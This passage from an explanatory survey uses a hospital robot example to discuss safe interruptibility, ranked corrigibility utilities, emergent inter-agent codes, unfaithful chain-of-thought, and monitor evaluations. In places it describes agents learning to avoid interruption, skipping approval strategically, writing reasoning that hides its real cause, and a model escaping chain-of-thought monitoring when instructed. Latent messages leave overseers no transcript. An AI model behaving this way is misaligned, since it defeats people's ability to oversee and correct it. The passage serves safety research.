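| Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) | The one with the highest sum over all modules |

Separate Q-learning produces the two 9s. Under Sarsa, when the robot waits and then waits again, each module updates using its value for waiting, not for delivering. With $\alpha=1$, each 9 becomes 8.1, and the total falls from 18 to 16.2. After six such updates, the total is about 9.6, less than 10, so the robot moves. If the robot then settles on going left, waiting is worth 9 to the medicine module and 0 to the linen module.

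Russell and Zimdars report that the robot learns the best overall behaviour if every module uses Sarsa, but not if every module uses separate Q-learning. However, Sarsa has a drawback for explanations because its values include the effects of random actions that the robot sometimes tries while learning. For example, a corridor beside a staircase may look worse than it is because the robot occasionally swerved there while experimenting.

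Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this with drQ, which assumes that the agent will next take the arbitrator's best action, even if the agent actually takes a different one. They prove that each module's values become correct if the agent can store them in a table and keeps trying every action in every situation. The proof doesn't cover the neural-network version, but that version's values came very close to the true ones in Cliffworld.

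Laroche and colleagues studied the same rule and found no general guarantee when modules observe only part of the situation. If the medicine module doesn't receive the linen orders, it has no information about why the arbitrator sometimes turns right. As the linen module learns, the arbitrator's choices also change for reasons the medicine module can't detect. Giving each module a small, separate part of the situation therefore makes it easier to train but weakens the proof that its value estimates are correct.

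Separate learning can still work well. In a maze game based on Ms. Pac-Man, Laroche and colleagues found that it scored about as well as learning from the arbitrator's choices, but became very unstable once they added noise. A hospital that tested a robot only in quiet corridors could therefore miss this instability.

### When the operator steps in

When a robot learns from the actions it actually takes, human intervention creates a new problem because it can teach the robot behavior nobody intended. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Ignoring travel time, going out is then worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors even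 on dry days.

A safely interruptible agent obeys an interruption but learns to behave as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) describes this as one part of corrigibility.

Orseau and Armstrong begin by treating an interruption as a change in the agent's action, not as an event in the world. In the hospital, this depends on what the software records. If the operator's stop cuts power to the wheels while the log records "drove forward", a module using any learning rule in the table will learn that driving forward there does not move the robot. The arbitrator should instead record that the robot stopped, which is another reason to route stop commands through it.

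The choice of $a'$ also affects whether a learner is safely interruptible. Ordinary Q-learning, with a single learner, is safely interruptible because its update always uses the next action with the highest estimated value, even when the operator forces a different one. Sarsa is not, because its update uses the action the agent takes, including any action the operator imposes. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change to Sarsa, so that during an interruption the update uses an action the agent would have chosen by itself.

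The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, which it can't do where people always interrupt it. The agent therefore ignores some interruptions early on and obeys more of them over time. A hospital could not accept this for an emergency stop. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the robot ignores 10% of stop requests on its hundredth visit to a situation and 1% on its ten-thousandth. The hospital could let the robot try the forbidden actions in a simulator and make the real stop work every time, but the guarantee would then depend on the simulator.

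The proof also assumes the designers chose the right reward. If the operator keeps stopping the robot because a corridor is dangerous, a safely interruptible robot learns nothing from this and will keep proposing the corridor until someone changes its reward. By contrast, the system that Basich and colleagues built uses overrides to learn when to ask for help. A hospital might want to combine the two approaches, so that overrides change how much the robot may do alone but not how it values its routes.

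Planned interruptions need a different treatment, which Orseau and Armstrong leave open. If the hospital shuts its robots down at 2 a.m. every night, a robot should not resist the shutdown, but it should plan for it and avoid starting a delivery at 1:58.

### Interruptions that reach other learners

An agent can also learn from interruptions to another agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, while Bob, in the car behind, never does. Both cars receive more reward when they travel fast, and Adam is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. Adam's brake still works, but he no longer dares to use it, even on a snowy road.

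The researchers define safety for several agents learning at once by two requirements. The agents must keep exploring everything, and what an agent learns from a given situation and action must not depend on how often people interrupt. The researchers could not define safety by whether each agent learns its single best behaviour, because the best behaviour for one agent depends on the others.

Human intervention can distort an agent's value estimates if the agent ignores what other agents do. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and score a point if they match, but an operator keeps forcing the first to choose 0 and the second to choose 1. If the first agent records only its own choices, it learns that 0 rarely scores, even though 0 is a good choice when the second agent is free to match it. If it records both agents' choices, it learns that 0 scores only when the second agent also chooses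 0, which is true however often the operator intervenes.

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that agents which record everyone's actions meet their definition if the learning rule doesn't depend on interruptions. Q-learning and the repaired form of Sarsa satisfy this condition. Agents that record only their own actions can also meet the definition if they receive a signal whenever any agent is interrupted and discard those steps.

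Discarding steps is safe only when the interruption doesn't depend on what happens next. Suppose the hospital's operator stops the robot only after someone walks out of a doorway. If the robot deletes every such moment from its records, it learns that nobody ever walks out. A neural network may also adapt too closely to the situations that interruptions push it into, a problem the researchers leave open.

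### Whether one learning rule can do both jobs

These results conflict. The modules' values must reflect what the whole robot will do next for their sum to be accurate, but they must leave out what the operator will make it do next for the robot to be safely interruptible. None of these papers discusses this conflict. Both the conflict and the attempt to resolve it below are inferences from their combined results.

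Suppose the robot is at a junction and has time for one delivery. Going left takes it to a ward door and, one step later, to a medicine delivery worth 10. Going right leads to a linen delivery worth 8, also one step later. The operator stops the robot at the ward door on half of its visits, which ends the trip without a delivery. With a discount factor of 0.9, the modules' values would eventually add up as follows:

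| Learning rule | Wait | Left | Right | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Q-learning | 14.6 | 9 | 7.2 | Waits forever |
| Sarsa | 6.5 | 4.5 | 7.2 | Avoids the ward door |
| Repaired Sarsa | 8.1 | 9 | 7.2 | Goes left |

Each module's value estimates should account for the other module but not for the operator's interruptions. Separate Q-learning leaves out both, while Sarsa includes both. The repaired version calculates each module's estimates using the next action that the arbitrator would have chosen without the operator, and the robot makes the right choice.

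This is not just luck with the numbers. If all the modules use the same $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $a'$, then adding up their updates gives

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\,[\,r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')\,]$$

where $Q$ and $r$ are the sums over the modules. This is exactly the update that a single agent would make. Orseau and Armstrong's proof for one agent therefore applies to the robot's total, provided that every module sees the whole situation and the proof's other conditions hold. The same argument works for drQ, whose total follows ordinary Q-learning. It may be the better choice for explanations, because Juozapaitis and colleagues also proved that its separate values become correct.

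To learn this way, the modules need two signals from the arbitrator at each step: the action the robot took and the action the arbitrator would have chosen. A design that sends only wheel commands back to the modules can't provide the second signal.

The repair also means the values no longer predict what will happen. In the example, the robot reports 9 for going left, but because the operator stops half of these trips, they are worth only 4.5 on average. A ward that relied on the robot's estimate would expect its medicine too often. The hospital could use the uninterrupted values only for choosing actions, and keep a separate forecast that includes interruptions to tell nurses when to expect deliveries. An operator would need to know which of the two the screen was showing.

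The argument is weakest for the robots people are most likely to build, because their modules would see different parts of the situation and use neural networks, and none of these proofs covers either case. Designers would have to test the effect of interruptions by experiment, for example by comparing the routes a robot prefers after a month of frequent interruptions with those it prefers after a month with few interruptions.

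### Ranking instead of adding

Safe interruptibility keeps a robot from learning to avoid interruptions, but doesn't give it a reason to accept them. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) distinguishes safe interruptibility, which acts on the learning rule, from corrigibility, which acts on the utility function and therefore on what the agent is trying to achieve.

If willingness to obey is one of the values being summed, other values can outweigh it. Suppose obeying a stop command scores 5 for deference and −8 for the task, while carrying on scores 0 for both. Obeying totals −3 and carrying on totals 0, so the robot carries on. If the robot instead ranks deference above the task, it compares the deference scores first and stops, because 5 is higher than 0. The task scores would matter only if the deference scores were equal.

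Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes five separate scores, or utility heads, in a fixed order:

| Rank | Head | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | Waiting for a person's approval instead of acting or switching itself off |
| 2 | Switch access | Keeping the off-switch working |
| 3 | Truthfulness | Sending only true messages |
| 4 | Low impact | Leaving other goals as achievable as before |
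| 5 | Task | Doing the job |

In practice, Nayebi builds the ranking as a weighted sum with large gaps between the weights. Deference, for example, has to satisfy

$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5$$

where each $\alpha$ is the weight of the head with that number and $B$ is the largest possible size of the task score. Deference then outweighs anything that the agent could gain on truthfulness, low impact and the task together.

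This works only if the task score has a limit. In the example above, doubling the weight of deference makes obeying worth 10 − 8 = 2, so the robot stops. If stopping during an urgent delivery could lose 20 task points, the same robot would carry on.

For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best policy under these weights always waits for approval, preserves the switch and tells the truth. The proof holds even if the person makes mistakes, and whatever the person and the machine each know. In the partially observable off-switch game, by contrast, a change in what the two sides could tell each other made the robot ask less often. Nayebi's agent always asks because it earns points directly for asking, whatever answer it expects.

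An obedient agent can still do harm if people approve the wrong actions. To show that people benefit, Nayebi also assumes that the overseer switches the agent off whenever its action would be worse than a shutdown. The operators who click "approve" without looking would break this assumption, even though the robot would still wait for their approval.

The top-ranked head also rules out adjustable autonomy. The agent gets its deference point only by waiting for approval, so it must ask before every action, including each change of steering. A hospital could apply the scheme to route planning alone, but the proof would then not cover the steering.

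### Where the proof for longer tasks stops

Ranking becomes harder to guarantee when an agent looks ahead. Suppose a robot earns 1 deference point each time it asks and −1 each time it acts without asking. It predicts that if it asks now, the operator will switch it off for the night, and it earns nothing while off. If it skips this request, it can ask ten more times later. With a discount factor of 0.9, asking now is worth 1 point, while skipping is worth about 4.9, which is −1 now plus about 5.9 from the later requests. The robot therefore acts without asking once so that it can defer more often afterwards. Ranking deference first doesn't prevent this, because the points for both options come from the deference head.

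Nayebi's theorem for longer tasks avoids such cases by requiring large safety margins. The margins must exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the first four weights plus $B\alpha_5$. But the margin for low impact is always smaller than $\alpha_4$, while $B_{\max}$ is more than $4\alpha_4$, because the first three weights are each larger than the fourth. All the conditions can therefore hold only if

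$$\alpha_4>\frac{8\alpha_4\gamma}{1-\gamma},\quad\text{that is, if }\gamma<\tfrac19.$$

An agent within this limit discounts a reward one step away to less than 1/9 of its full value, and a reward two steps away to less than 1/81. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.99. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights for agents that look further ahead, but $B_{\max}$ grows with the weights, so wider gaps can't satisfy the condition.

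The theorem also allows for heads that the agent has learned imperfectly. It limits the chance of any violation to the size of the errors multiplied by several factors, one of which grows more than ninefold with each extra step. For a ten-step task, this factor is more than 387 million, so the limit is useful only if the errors are tiny. An agent with ranked heads might still behave well on a long task, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

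Someone might also tamper with the agent after its designers have finished. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break the rules. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if some other program finishes running, which no general method can predict. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, so an inspector could test a robot for one shift but could not certify that it will never break the rules.

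Nayebi suggests ways to build each head with today's language models, but offers only proofs and does not test a trained agent. The proposed measures of truthfulness and impact work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), and extending them to agents that run for hours would need more data. The impact measure also needs further development to handle a robot's continuous movements.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) focuses on whether an agent lets people switch it off, leaving out honesty and the repair of safety equipment. It defines the problem relative to particular circumstances. A hospital could apply this by listing the situations in which a stop must work, such as a crowded ward or a lost connection, and testing each one.

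*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as an obstacle to an agent, whatever its goal. A high-ranked deference head has to counteract the resulting pressure to avoid override. The paper acknowledges that training could make deference stable by rewarding it and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown, but its concern would still apply in situations unlike those in training. A learned deference head has the same weakness. If the robot practised stopping only in quiet corridors, its deference score may be wrong during an evacuation, and ranking that score first would give the error priority over everything else.

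## Explaining learned codes and messages in ordinary language

Designers decide what a value estimate means before the robot learns the numbers, but modules that learn together can also develop signals whose meaning nobody chose. Suppose the hospital connects the perception module to the motion module through a channel that carries one of four symbols with no assigned meaning, and rewards the robot for fast deliveries without collisions.

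At first, the perception module sends symbols at random. If it happens to send symbol 3 when a bed is ahead and the motion module slows down, the robot avoids a collision, and training strengthens both responses. Over thousands of trips, the symbols become a working code. With four situations and four symbols, 24 codes work equally well, and the reward doesn't favour codes that a person could guess. The code may also group situations in an unfamiliar way, for example by using one symbol for beds, linen carts and wet floors because the robot slows down for all three.

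A robot may deliver well while using a code that no operator can read. Many learned channels carry long lists of numbers instead of symbols, which makes the code harder to interpret. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that an agent can use a word one way when sending and another way when receiving, so a dictionary of the messages it sends may fail for those it receives.

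### Matching a code to human phrases

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) presents an early method for reading such codes. The researchers trained pairs of small neural networks on cooperative games. In one game, two cars that could not see each other had to cross a junction without colliding, and they exchanged messages of 64 numbers. A person could not tell from the numbers whether the cars were sending their coordinates or only announcing when they entered the junction.

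Ordinary machine translation learns from texts that exist in both languages, but nobody speaks both English and a learned code. Andreas and colleagues instead treated two messages as equivalent if they lead a listener to the same belief about the sender's situation. The method has four steps:

1. Record the networks playing the game, and record people playing it with messages in words.
2. Estimate how likely each coded message and each human phrase is in each situation.
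3. Use Bayes' rule to calculate what a listener should believe after receiving each one.
4. Translate each coded message into the phrase that produces the closest belief, averaged over the contexts where the message occurs.

Suppose the hospital's corridor is equally likely to contain a bed, contain a person or be clear. The perception module sends symbol 3 in 90% of the cases with a bed, 10% of those with a person and none of those with a clear corridor. A listener who receives symbol 3 should therefore be 90% sure of a bed and 10% sure of a person. Operators who drive the robot by hand use four phrases:

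| Phrase | How often operators use it (bed / person / clear) | Listener's belief (bed / person / clear) | Distance from symbol 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "On my way" | 70% / 70% / 70% | 33% / 33% / 33% | 0.77 |
| "Bed ahead" | 24% / 6% / 0% | 80% / 20% / 0% | 0.04 |
| "Person ahead" | 6% / 24% / 0% | 20% / 80% / 0% | 1.15 |
| "All clear" | 0% / 0% / 30% | 0% / 0% / 100% | Infinite |

The distance between the belief from code $z$ and the belief from phrase $z'$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

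$$D=\sum_x p(x\mid z)\,\ln\frac{p(x\mid z)}{p(x\mid z')}$$

The method chooses "Bed ahead". A translator that picked the phrase operators use most often in the same situations would choose "On my way", which is common in every situation and so gives the listener no information.

Andreas and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward is lost when the listener acts on a translation. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the listener chooses the best action given their beliefs, translation reduces the average reward by at most $\sqrt{2D}$. For "Bed ahead" that limit is about 0.27. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 would require a distance $D$ of 0.005 or less, so the guarantee is weak unless a phrase fits almost exactly.

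A translator could instead choose whichever phrase makes the listener act correctly, but this can require a false statement. In the researchers' example, a listener must pull one of two levers depending on a shape's size, but knows only the words "few" and "many", which describe its number of sides. For a hexagon, "many" is true, but only "few" leads to the correct lever. In the hospital, a translator might report a wet floor as "person ahead" because that makes the operator stop. Andreas and colleagues prioritized accurate beliefs over correct actions because they wanted people to understand the system.

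The results were mixed. In the driving game, a listener received a translated message and guessed which of two situations the sender had been in. A simple program stood in for the human listener and agreed with real people 77% of the time.

| Translation method | Code into words | Words into code |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 50% |
| Most common phrase or message | 45% | 45% |
| Closest belief | 57% | 61% |
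| No translation needed | 77% between people | 85% between networks |

The method beat both alternatives, but an operator who chooses correctly between two options 57% of the time has learned very little. Translation worked better in simpler games about colours and pictures of birds. The method always picks from a fixed list of phrases, even when none fits, so a hospital display could leave a message untranslated when its distance from the closest phrase is too large.

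### Whether the receiver uses the signal

An accurate translation can still mislead the operator if the message has no effect on the receiving module. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where a message varies with what the sender observes or does, from positive listening, where changing the message changes what the receiver does.

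Researchers trained two agents on games in which both could see a table of payoffs, exchanged symbols, and then chose their actions at the same moment. The payoffs changed every round. Each agent's symbols carried information about its next action, which looks like communication. The researchers then tried every possible symbol in each of 1,000 games. The symbol had almost no effect on the other agent's choice in 89% of games when each agent had two actions, and in 99.9% when each had eight.

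In another run, the researchers replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. The agents learned to signal their next action just as consistently, even though the signals could not help. This happened because the network computed an agent's action and its message from the same internal layers, so the message picked up traces of the action. When the researchers used separate networks, the link between message and action almost disappeared. The receivers also had little need for the messages, since they could predict the other agent's choice about as well from the payoff table.

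The hospital's robot could have the same fault. If one network produces both a route and a code for the motion module, the code will vary with the route even if the motion module doesn't use the code. A screen might then translate the code correctly for months without explaining anything about how the robot moves.

To find out how a message affects the motion module, the hospital can replay a moment in a simulator, swap in each of the other possible messages while keeping everything else fixed, and record how the module's choices change. Deleting the message is a worse test because a network may behave strangely when given an input that did not appear in its training. Measuring the average link between message and action can also fail. If symbol 2 makes the motion module speed up in empty corridors and slow down in crowded ones, the symbol can seem to have no effect when averaged over all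 corridors.

The simplest swap test covers only the receiver's next action. A message about a closed lift may matter ten minutes later, so the simulator would have to run for longer, and trying every message would take too long. Lowe and colleagues suggest trying a sample of likely messages instead.

### Training modules to use human words

Designers can also push the code towards human language during training. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016) describes a game in which a sender helps a receiver pick out the right image. The researchers mixed in a second task in which the sender had to give objects their usual names. Many of the sender's symbols then matched those names, and the pair still reached full coordination after 10,000 training rounds, half of them spent on the game.

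In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) went beyond labels and trained agents to describe what they observed in a language defined by people. These agents did better than agents that invented their own code, and worked better with new partners. Training with language can also help agents respond to people. In *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (2026), simulated rescue agents trained with language changed their strategy in about 70% of the cases where a person sent an update, compared with about 50% for agents trained without it.

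None of these three studies reports that human words made the agents worse at their task, but they are still likely to do so where people lack words for a useful distinction. When Andreas and colleagues translated the networks' colour codes into English, listeners did slightly better than with descriptions from human speakers, apparently because the networks had found a better way to tell colours apart. A network restricted to imitating those speakers might never have found it. Someone also has to supply the human descriptions. A module that has learned the word "bed" could still start using it for linen carts if doing so earned more reward, so the swap test remains useful when the signals are English words.

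### What sentences between agents leave out

Language-model agents already write in ordinary sentences, but their explanations can be unfaithful, giving a plausible reason instead of the one that actually drove the decision. A model produces an explanation in the same way as any other text, by generating likely words, and nothing forces those words to match the computation that led to the decision.

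Suppose a language model plans the hospital's routes. It chooses the lift in 30 of 100 test runs when the delivery order has no note, and in 70 of 100 when a note says that the head nurse likes the lift. Whenever it chooses the lift, it tells the next agent that the lift is less crowded. The note accounts for about 40 of the 70 choices, but no single message looks wrong. Someone can detect the note's influence only by running the case many times with and without it.

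OpenAI uses tests of this kind. Its models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how well a second model, the monitor, can determine from this text what the first model did. In some tests, the researchers add a hint and check whether the monitor can detect that the hint changed the answer. In others, the monitor has to identify the steps of a solution, or whether the model cheated on a programming task. The score depends both on how many real cases the monitor catches and on how many other cases it correctly leaves unflagged, so a monitor gets no credit for flagging everything.

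GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them empty, and left out evidence the monitor needed. When Astra wrote at length, the gap mostly closed, except on two sets of tests. In those tests, the added material shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to justify them independently, much like the planner's remark about the crowded lift.

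Astra's final answers improved in some respects. In one set of health questions, they mentioned the added material more often than Sol's did, even though Astra's reasoning became less informative. Final answers are the closest thing in these tests to the messages agents send each other, so this result is mildly encouraging for someone who reads only those messages. Overall, though, monitors did much worse when they saw only a model's actions and answers than when they could also read its reasoning. Designs such as *MadAgents*, which keep private reasoning out of the shared conversation, leave the overseer with the weaker evidence.

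OpenAI also tested whether models can control their written reasoning when asked, for example by avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. When asked not to think about a trivia question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. This shows that the written reasoning can be unrelated to the answer, at least for easy questions. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning inside unrelated text when a task requires working things out.

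OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra can sometimes escape monitoring when testers instruct it to, and concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. It also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. Both findings can be true, but Astra's ability to escape monitoring makes its better behavior harder to confirm from its own text.

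This decline was a known risk. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-signed a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo noted after Astra's release. Some of the concern is about Astra's looped Transformers, which pass an internal state through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before writing a word (Fortune, 2026). Several safety experts feared that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI is confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning text, and links this control to the model's growing ability to act or answer without written reasoning.

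### Messages without words

Some researchers have models communicate without text. As a language model processes a passage, it stores lists of numbers for every token at every layer in a KV cache, and looks them up later instead of processing the passage again. A latent message sends internal numbers like these directly to another model.

In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a small network that converts one model's cache into a second model's format and adds it to the second model's cache. The two models stay unchanged and can come from different companies. With one pair of very small models, exchanging text took about 1.6 seconds per question, including 1.3 seconds to write the message, while exchanging the cache took less than half a second.

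Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, also removed the words from each agent's reasoning. Normally a model turns its final internal state into a word, which then becomes its next input. Their system, LatentMAS, instead uses the state as the next input after a small mathematical adjustment. Each agent takes up to 80 of these wordless steps and passes its whole cache to the next agent, and only the last agent writes text.

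| | Cache-to-Cache | LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training | A converter between the two models | None |
| Accuracy compared with text messages | About 3.1–5.4% higher on average | Up to 14.6% higher |
| Speed compared with text messages | 2.5 times faster on average | 4 to 4.3 times faster |
| What a person can still read | The question and the receiver's answer | The question and the last agent's answer |

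Both teams used small open models and questions whose answers a program could check. The accuracy gains were uneven. On one set of easy science questions, LatentMAS scored 2.2 points higher than text with the smallest model in the comparison, but 0.3 points lower with a larger one. The speed gain is easier to trust because it comes directly from writing fewer tokens.

When agents exchange caches of numbers instead of text, the overseer has no transcript. In a text system, an operator who reads "radiology corridor closed" can correct it to "open" before the next agent acts, but nobody can make that edit by hand in a cache. Writing everything out afterwards may not be practical. Zou and colleagues give a theoretical estimate that each wordless step of a model with 4 billion parameters could take about 236 tokens to express in full, so 40 steps could take more than 9,000 tokens.

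A cache can also carry information from text whose own entries have been deleted. Fu and colleagues placed worked examples before a question, let a model process both, and then deleted the examples' part of the cache. The model answered 62.3% of questions correctly, compared with 58.4% when it had never processed the examples and 63.4% when it kept their entries. The question's entries therefore preserved most of the benefit of the examples. An overseer who checked which text the remaining cache came from would find only the question, even though the examples had influenced those entries.

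A designer might have each agent write a short summary for the operator alongside its latent message. But the receiver would act on the cache, not the summary, so the summary could resemble the symbols in Lowe and colleagues' games, which varied with the sender's plans but affected nothing. The hospital could check the summary's accuracy by altering the cache and seeing whether the summary and the receiver's action change together.

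### Turning internal states into words

Several methods are meant to describe a model's internal state, which consists of numbers, in words. The simplest is a probe, a small program trained to detect one concept, such as "bed", in that state. A probe can detect information that the model never uses, a weakness shared by tests for positive signalling. Other methods train a network to answer questions about an internal state or to describe it in free text. The network's output can express whole ideas, but it may be invented.

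Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce a cheaper method called the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The researchers calculate how a tiny change in the state at one layer would alter the model's final state, and average the result over 1,000 varied prompts. This gives one grid of numbers, $J_\ell$, for each layer $\ell$. To read a state $h_\ell$, they compute

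$$\text{word scores}=W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

where "norm" rescales the result and $W_U$ is the model's own table for turning final states into words. The highest-scoring words are the readout. Averaging over many prompts separates what the state generally disposes the model to mention from what it happens to write in one passage.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2 silently. At one point in the copied sentence, the readout showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word appeared in the output.

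The researchers then changed the internal states to check that the model uses them. They asked the model to think of a sport, and the readout showed "soccer". When they replaced the soccer component with the rugby one, the model answered "rugby". Across many categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

Another test split the model's internal representation of each concept into the part that the lens can express and the remainder. Swapping the first part succeeded in 59% of trials and swapping the remainder in 5%, although the first part accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance. This is much stronger evidence than a probe provides, because it shows that changing the signal changes what the model reports.

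The readout can also show what a message omits. The researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, choosing an option the model had previously rejected. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the readout, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. An overseer who read only the answer would not have suspected any conflict.

The lens has several gaps:

- In its basic form it produces single tokens, so "bed" could mean that the model plans to avoid a bed or to deliver to one.
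- Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.
- The model can use information that never appears. It continued a story correctly in the past tense, but "past" showed up only when the researchers asked about the tense.

The last gap matters most for oversight. If "person" appears in the readout, the operator has a reason to check the corridor, but if the word is missing, the model may still have detected a person, and that may have affected its decision.

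The paper compares the readable part of the model to a global workspace, an idea from neuroscience in which specialised processors in the brain post information to a shared space where the others can use it. A language model resembles such a modular system only loosely, because the researchers found no obviously separable processors feeding the workspace. Layers pass internal states to later layers, and these states are signals in a broad sense. But a layer has no job that a person could take over, and the hospital could not require approval for one layer while letting the others run without it.

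The lens might still help with messages between real modules, because a latent message consists of internal states or numbers computed from them. LatentMAS offers a simpler option, since its wordless steps use the final states that a model would ordinarily turn into words. An overseer could list the most likely words at each step, although a state may contain much more information than the next word. Both ideas are inferences that need testing. The lens uses averages computed from ordinary text, which may not hold for a cache of wordless steps or one converted from another model. The hospital would have to repeat the swaps on its own latent messages before showing the readouts to an operator.

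## Tracing an outcome through several modules

An operator who can read every signal in a system may still not know why it did something. Suppose the hospital robot drives past a parked linen cart and hits a nurse who steps out from behind it. The motion module stops the robot whenever the chance of a person near its path is above 10%. The perception module estimated that chance at 15%, but it lists only objects with a probability of at least 20%. The list it sent to the motion module therefore included the cart but no person, and the motion module kept the robot moving.

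If each module explains only its own output, the perception module reports that it left out a weak guess, and the motion module reports that nobody was on the list. Both explanations are true, and both rules are sensible on their own. The collision happened because the rules didn't fit together, which neither explanation shows. An engineer who read only the motion module's explanation might lower its threshold to 5% to make it more cautious. This would change nothing, because the 15% guess never reached the motion module.

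### A recorder and an explainer for each module

Winikoff's *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* proposes a design for tracing a cause from one module to another. Each module gets a recorder, or "black box", that stores what the module received and did, and an explainer, a program that answers questions about that module. The explainers can use different methods because the modules work differently. For example, an explainer for a rule-based module can list the facts that triggered a rule, while one for an image classifier can highlight the part of the picture that mattered most.

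The user deals with a single interface, which passes each question to the right explainer and leaves out what the user already knows. The user therefore doesn't have to learn how the robot works inside. For example, a nurse can ask why the robot hit her without having to ask about a motion module.

Two features of the answers make tracing possible. The user can split an answer into parts and question each part separately. An answer can also refer to another module, which lets the interface send the next question there.

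Suppose the hospital's operator asks why the robot did not stop. The interface sends the question to the motion module's explainer, which finds the moment in its record. The explainer reports that the list showed no person, and that the robot doesn't stop for a parked cart if there is room to pass. The part about the list links to the perception module. When the operator asks why the list showed no person, the interface follows the link, and the perception module's explainer gives the 15% estimate and the 20% cut-off.

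The operator can then ask what would have happened with a cut-off of 10%. The perception module's explainer can compute that the list would have included a person, but only the motion module's explainer can compute that the robot would have stopped. The interface has to pass the altered list from the first explainer to the second.

In Winikoff's example, a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, and an investigator asks why it didn't stop. The system answers that another car was close behind and that it had no alternative manoeuvre. The investigator questions the second part and eventually learns that the image-processing module had failed to recognise the pedestrian as human because the packages they were carrying hid them. The system had therefore given priority to avoiding the other cars. The first answer was true, but an investigator who stopped there would have blamed the traffic and missed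 the recognition failure.

### What the design leaves unsolved

Winikoff's paper is a proposal and includes no experiment. It lists several problems a working system would have to solve, starting with how the interface chooses an explainer. If each action belongs to one module, a fixed index is enough. Otherwise, the software can tag each action with the module that selected it, or the interface can query every explainer, most of which would return no answer. These methods become unreliable when several modules contribute to one decision. In the hospital robot, the motion module can propose a speed of zero, the arbitrator can halt the wheels, and the route planner can avoid the corridor. Three explainers could each answer why the robot didn't stop, and the interface would have to combine their answers.

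Actions that the robot did not take are harder to explain, because there is nothing to tag. Explaining why the robot didn't take the lift requires information about what could have led it to do so. Either the recorders store the options that each module rejected, or the explainers rerun the modules under different circumstances.

Rerunning a module requires its original inputs, which can take up a lot of space. A robot that works ten hours a day and saves ten one-megabyte camera images a second would produce 360 gigabytes a day. Saving only the perception module's lists, at two kilobytes each, would take 0.72 gigabytes. An engineer could see from the lists that the nurse was missing from them, but not why. The hospital could keep images only from the minute before a collision or an emergency stop, but it would then lose the images of near misses, where the robot should have stopped but nothing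 triggered the recording. Winikoff points to debugging tools that store only key information and can still return a program to any earlier moment. *The “Why did you do that?” Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) takes a related approach, adapting methods for debugging agent programs to answer questions from a robot's users.

The records also need protection from tampering, since a hospital or manufacturer facing a lawsuit might want to change them. Winikoff suggests encryption or separate hardware. These can make the records difficult to change later, but they don't ensure that the original entries were correct.

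### A test on a home robot

In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) built a similar system and tested it on a real robot in a studio apartment. The robot could navigate, speak, ask people for help and recommend pizzas, and a planner combined these skills into tasks. Each of the five modules had its own explainer. The explainer for asking for help, for instance, used a causal model to work out what would have needed to be different for the robot to succeed. A selector chose one explainer for each question. If a skill had failed, it chose that skill's explainer. Otherwise, a language model chose the explainer that best fitted the question.

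The researchers created 20 situations, such as a blocked path or a person who refused to help. They varied the instructions and the questions to get 180 test cases, and compared HEXAR with two alternatives that had the same information. Three of the researchers scored the answers without knowing which system produced them.

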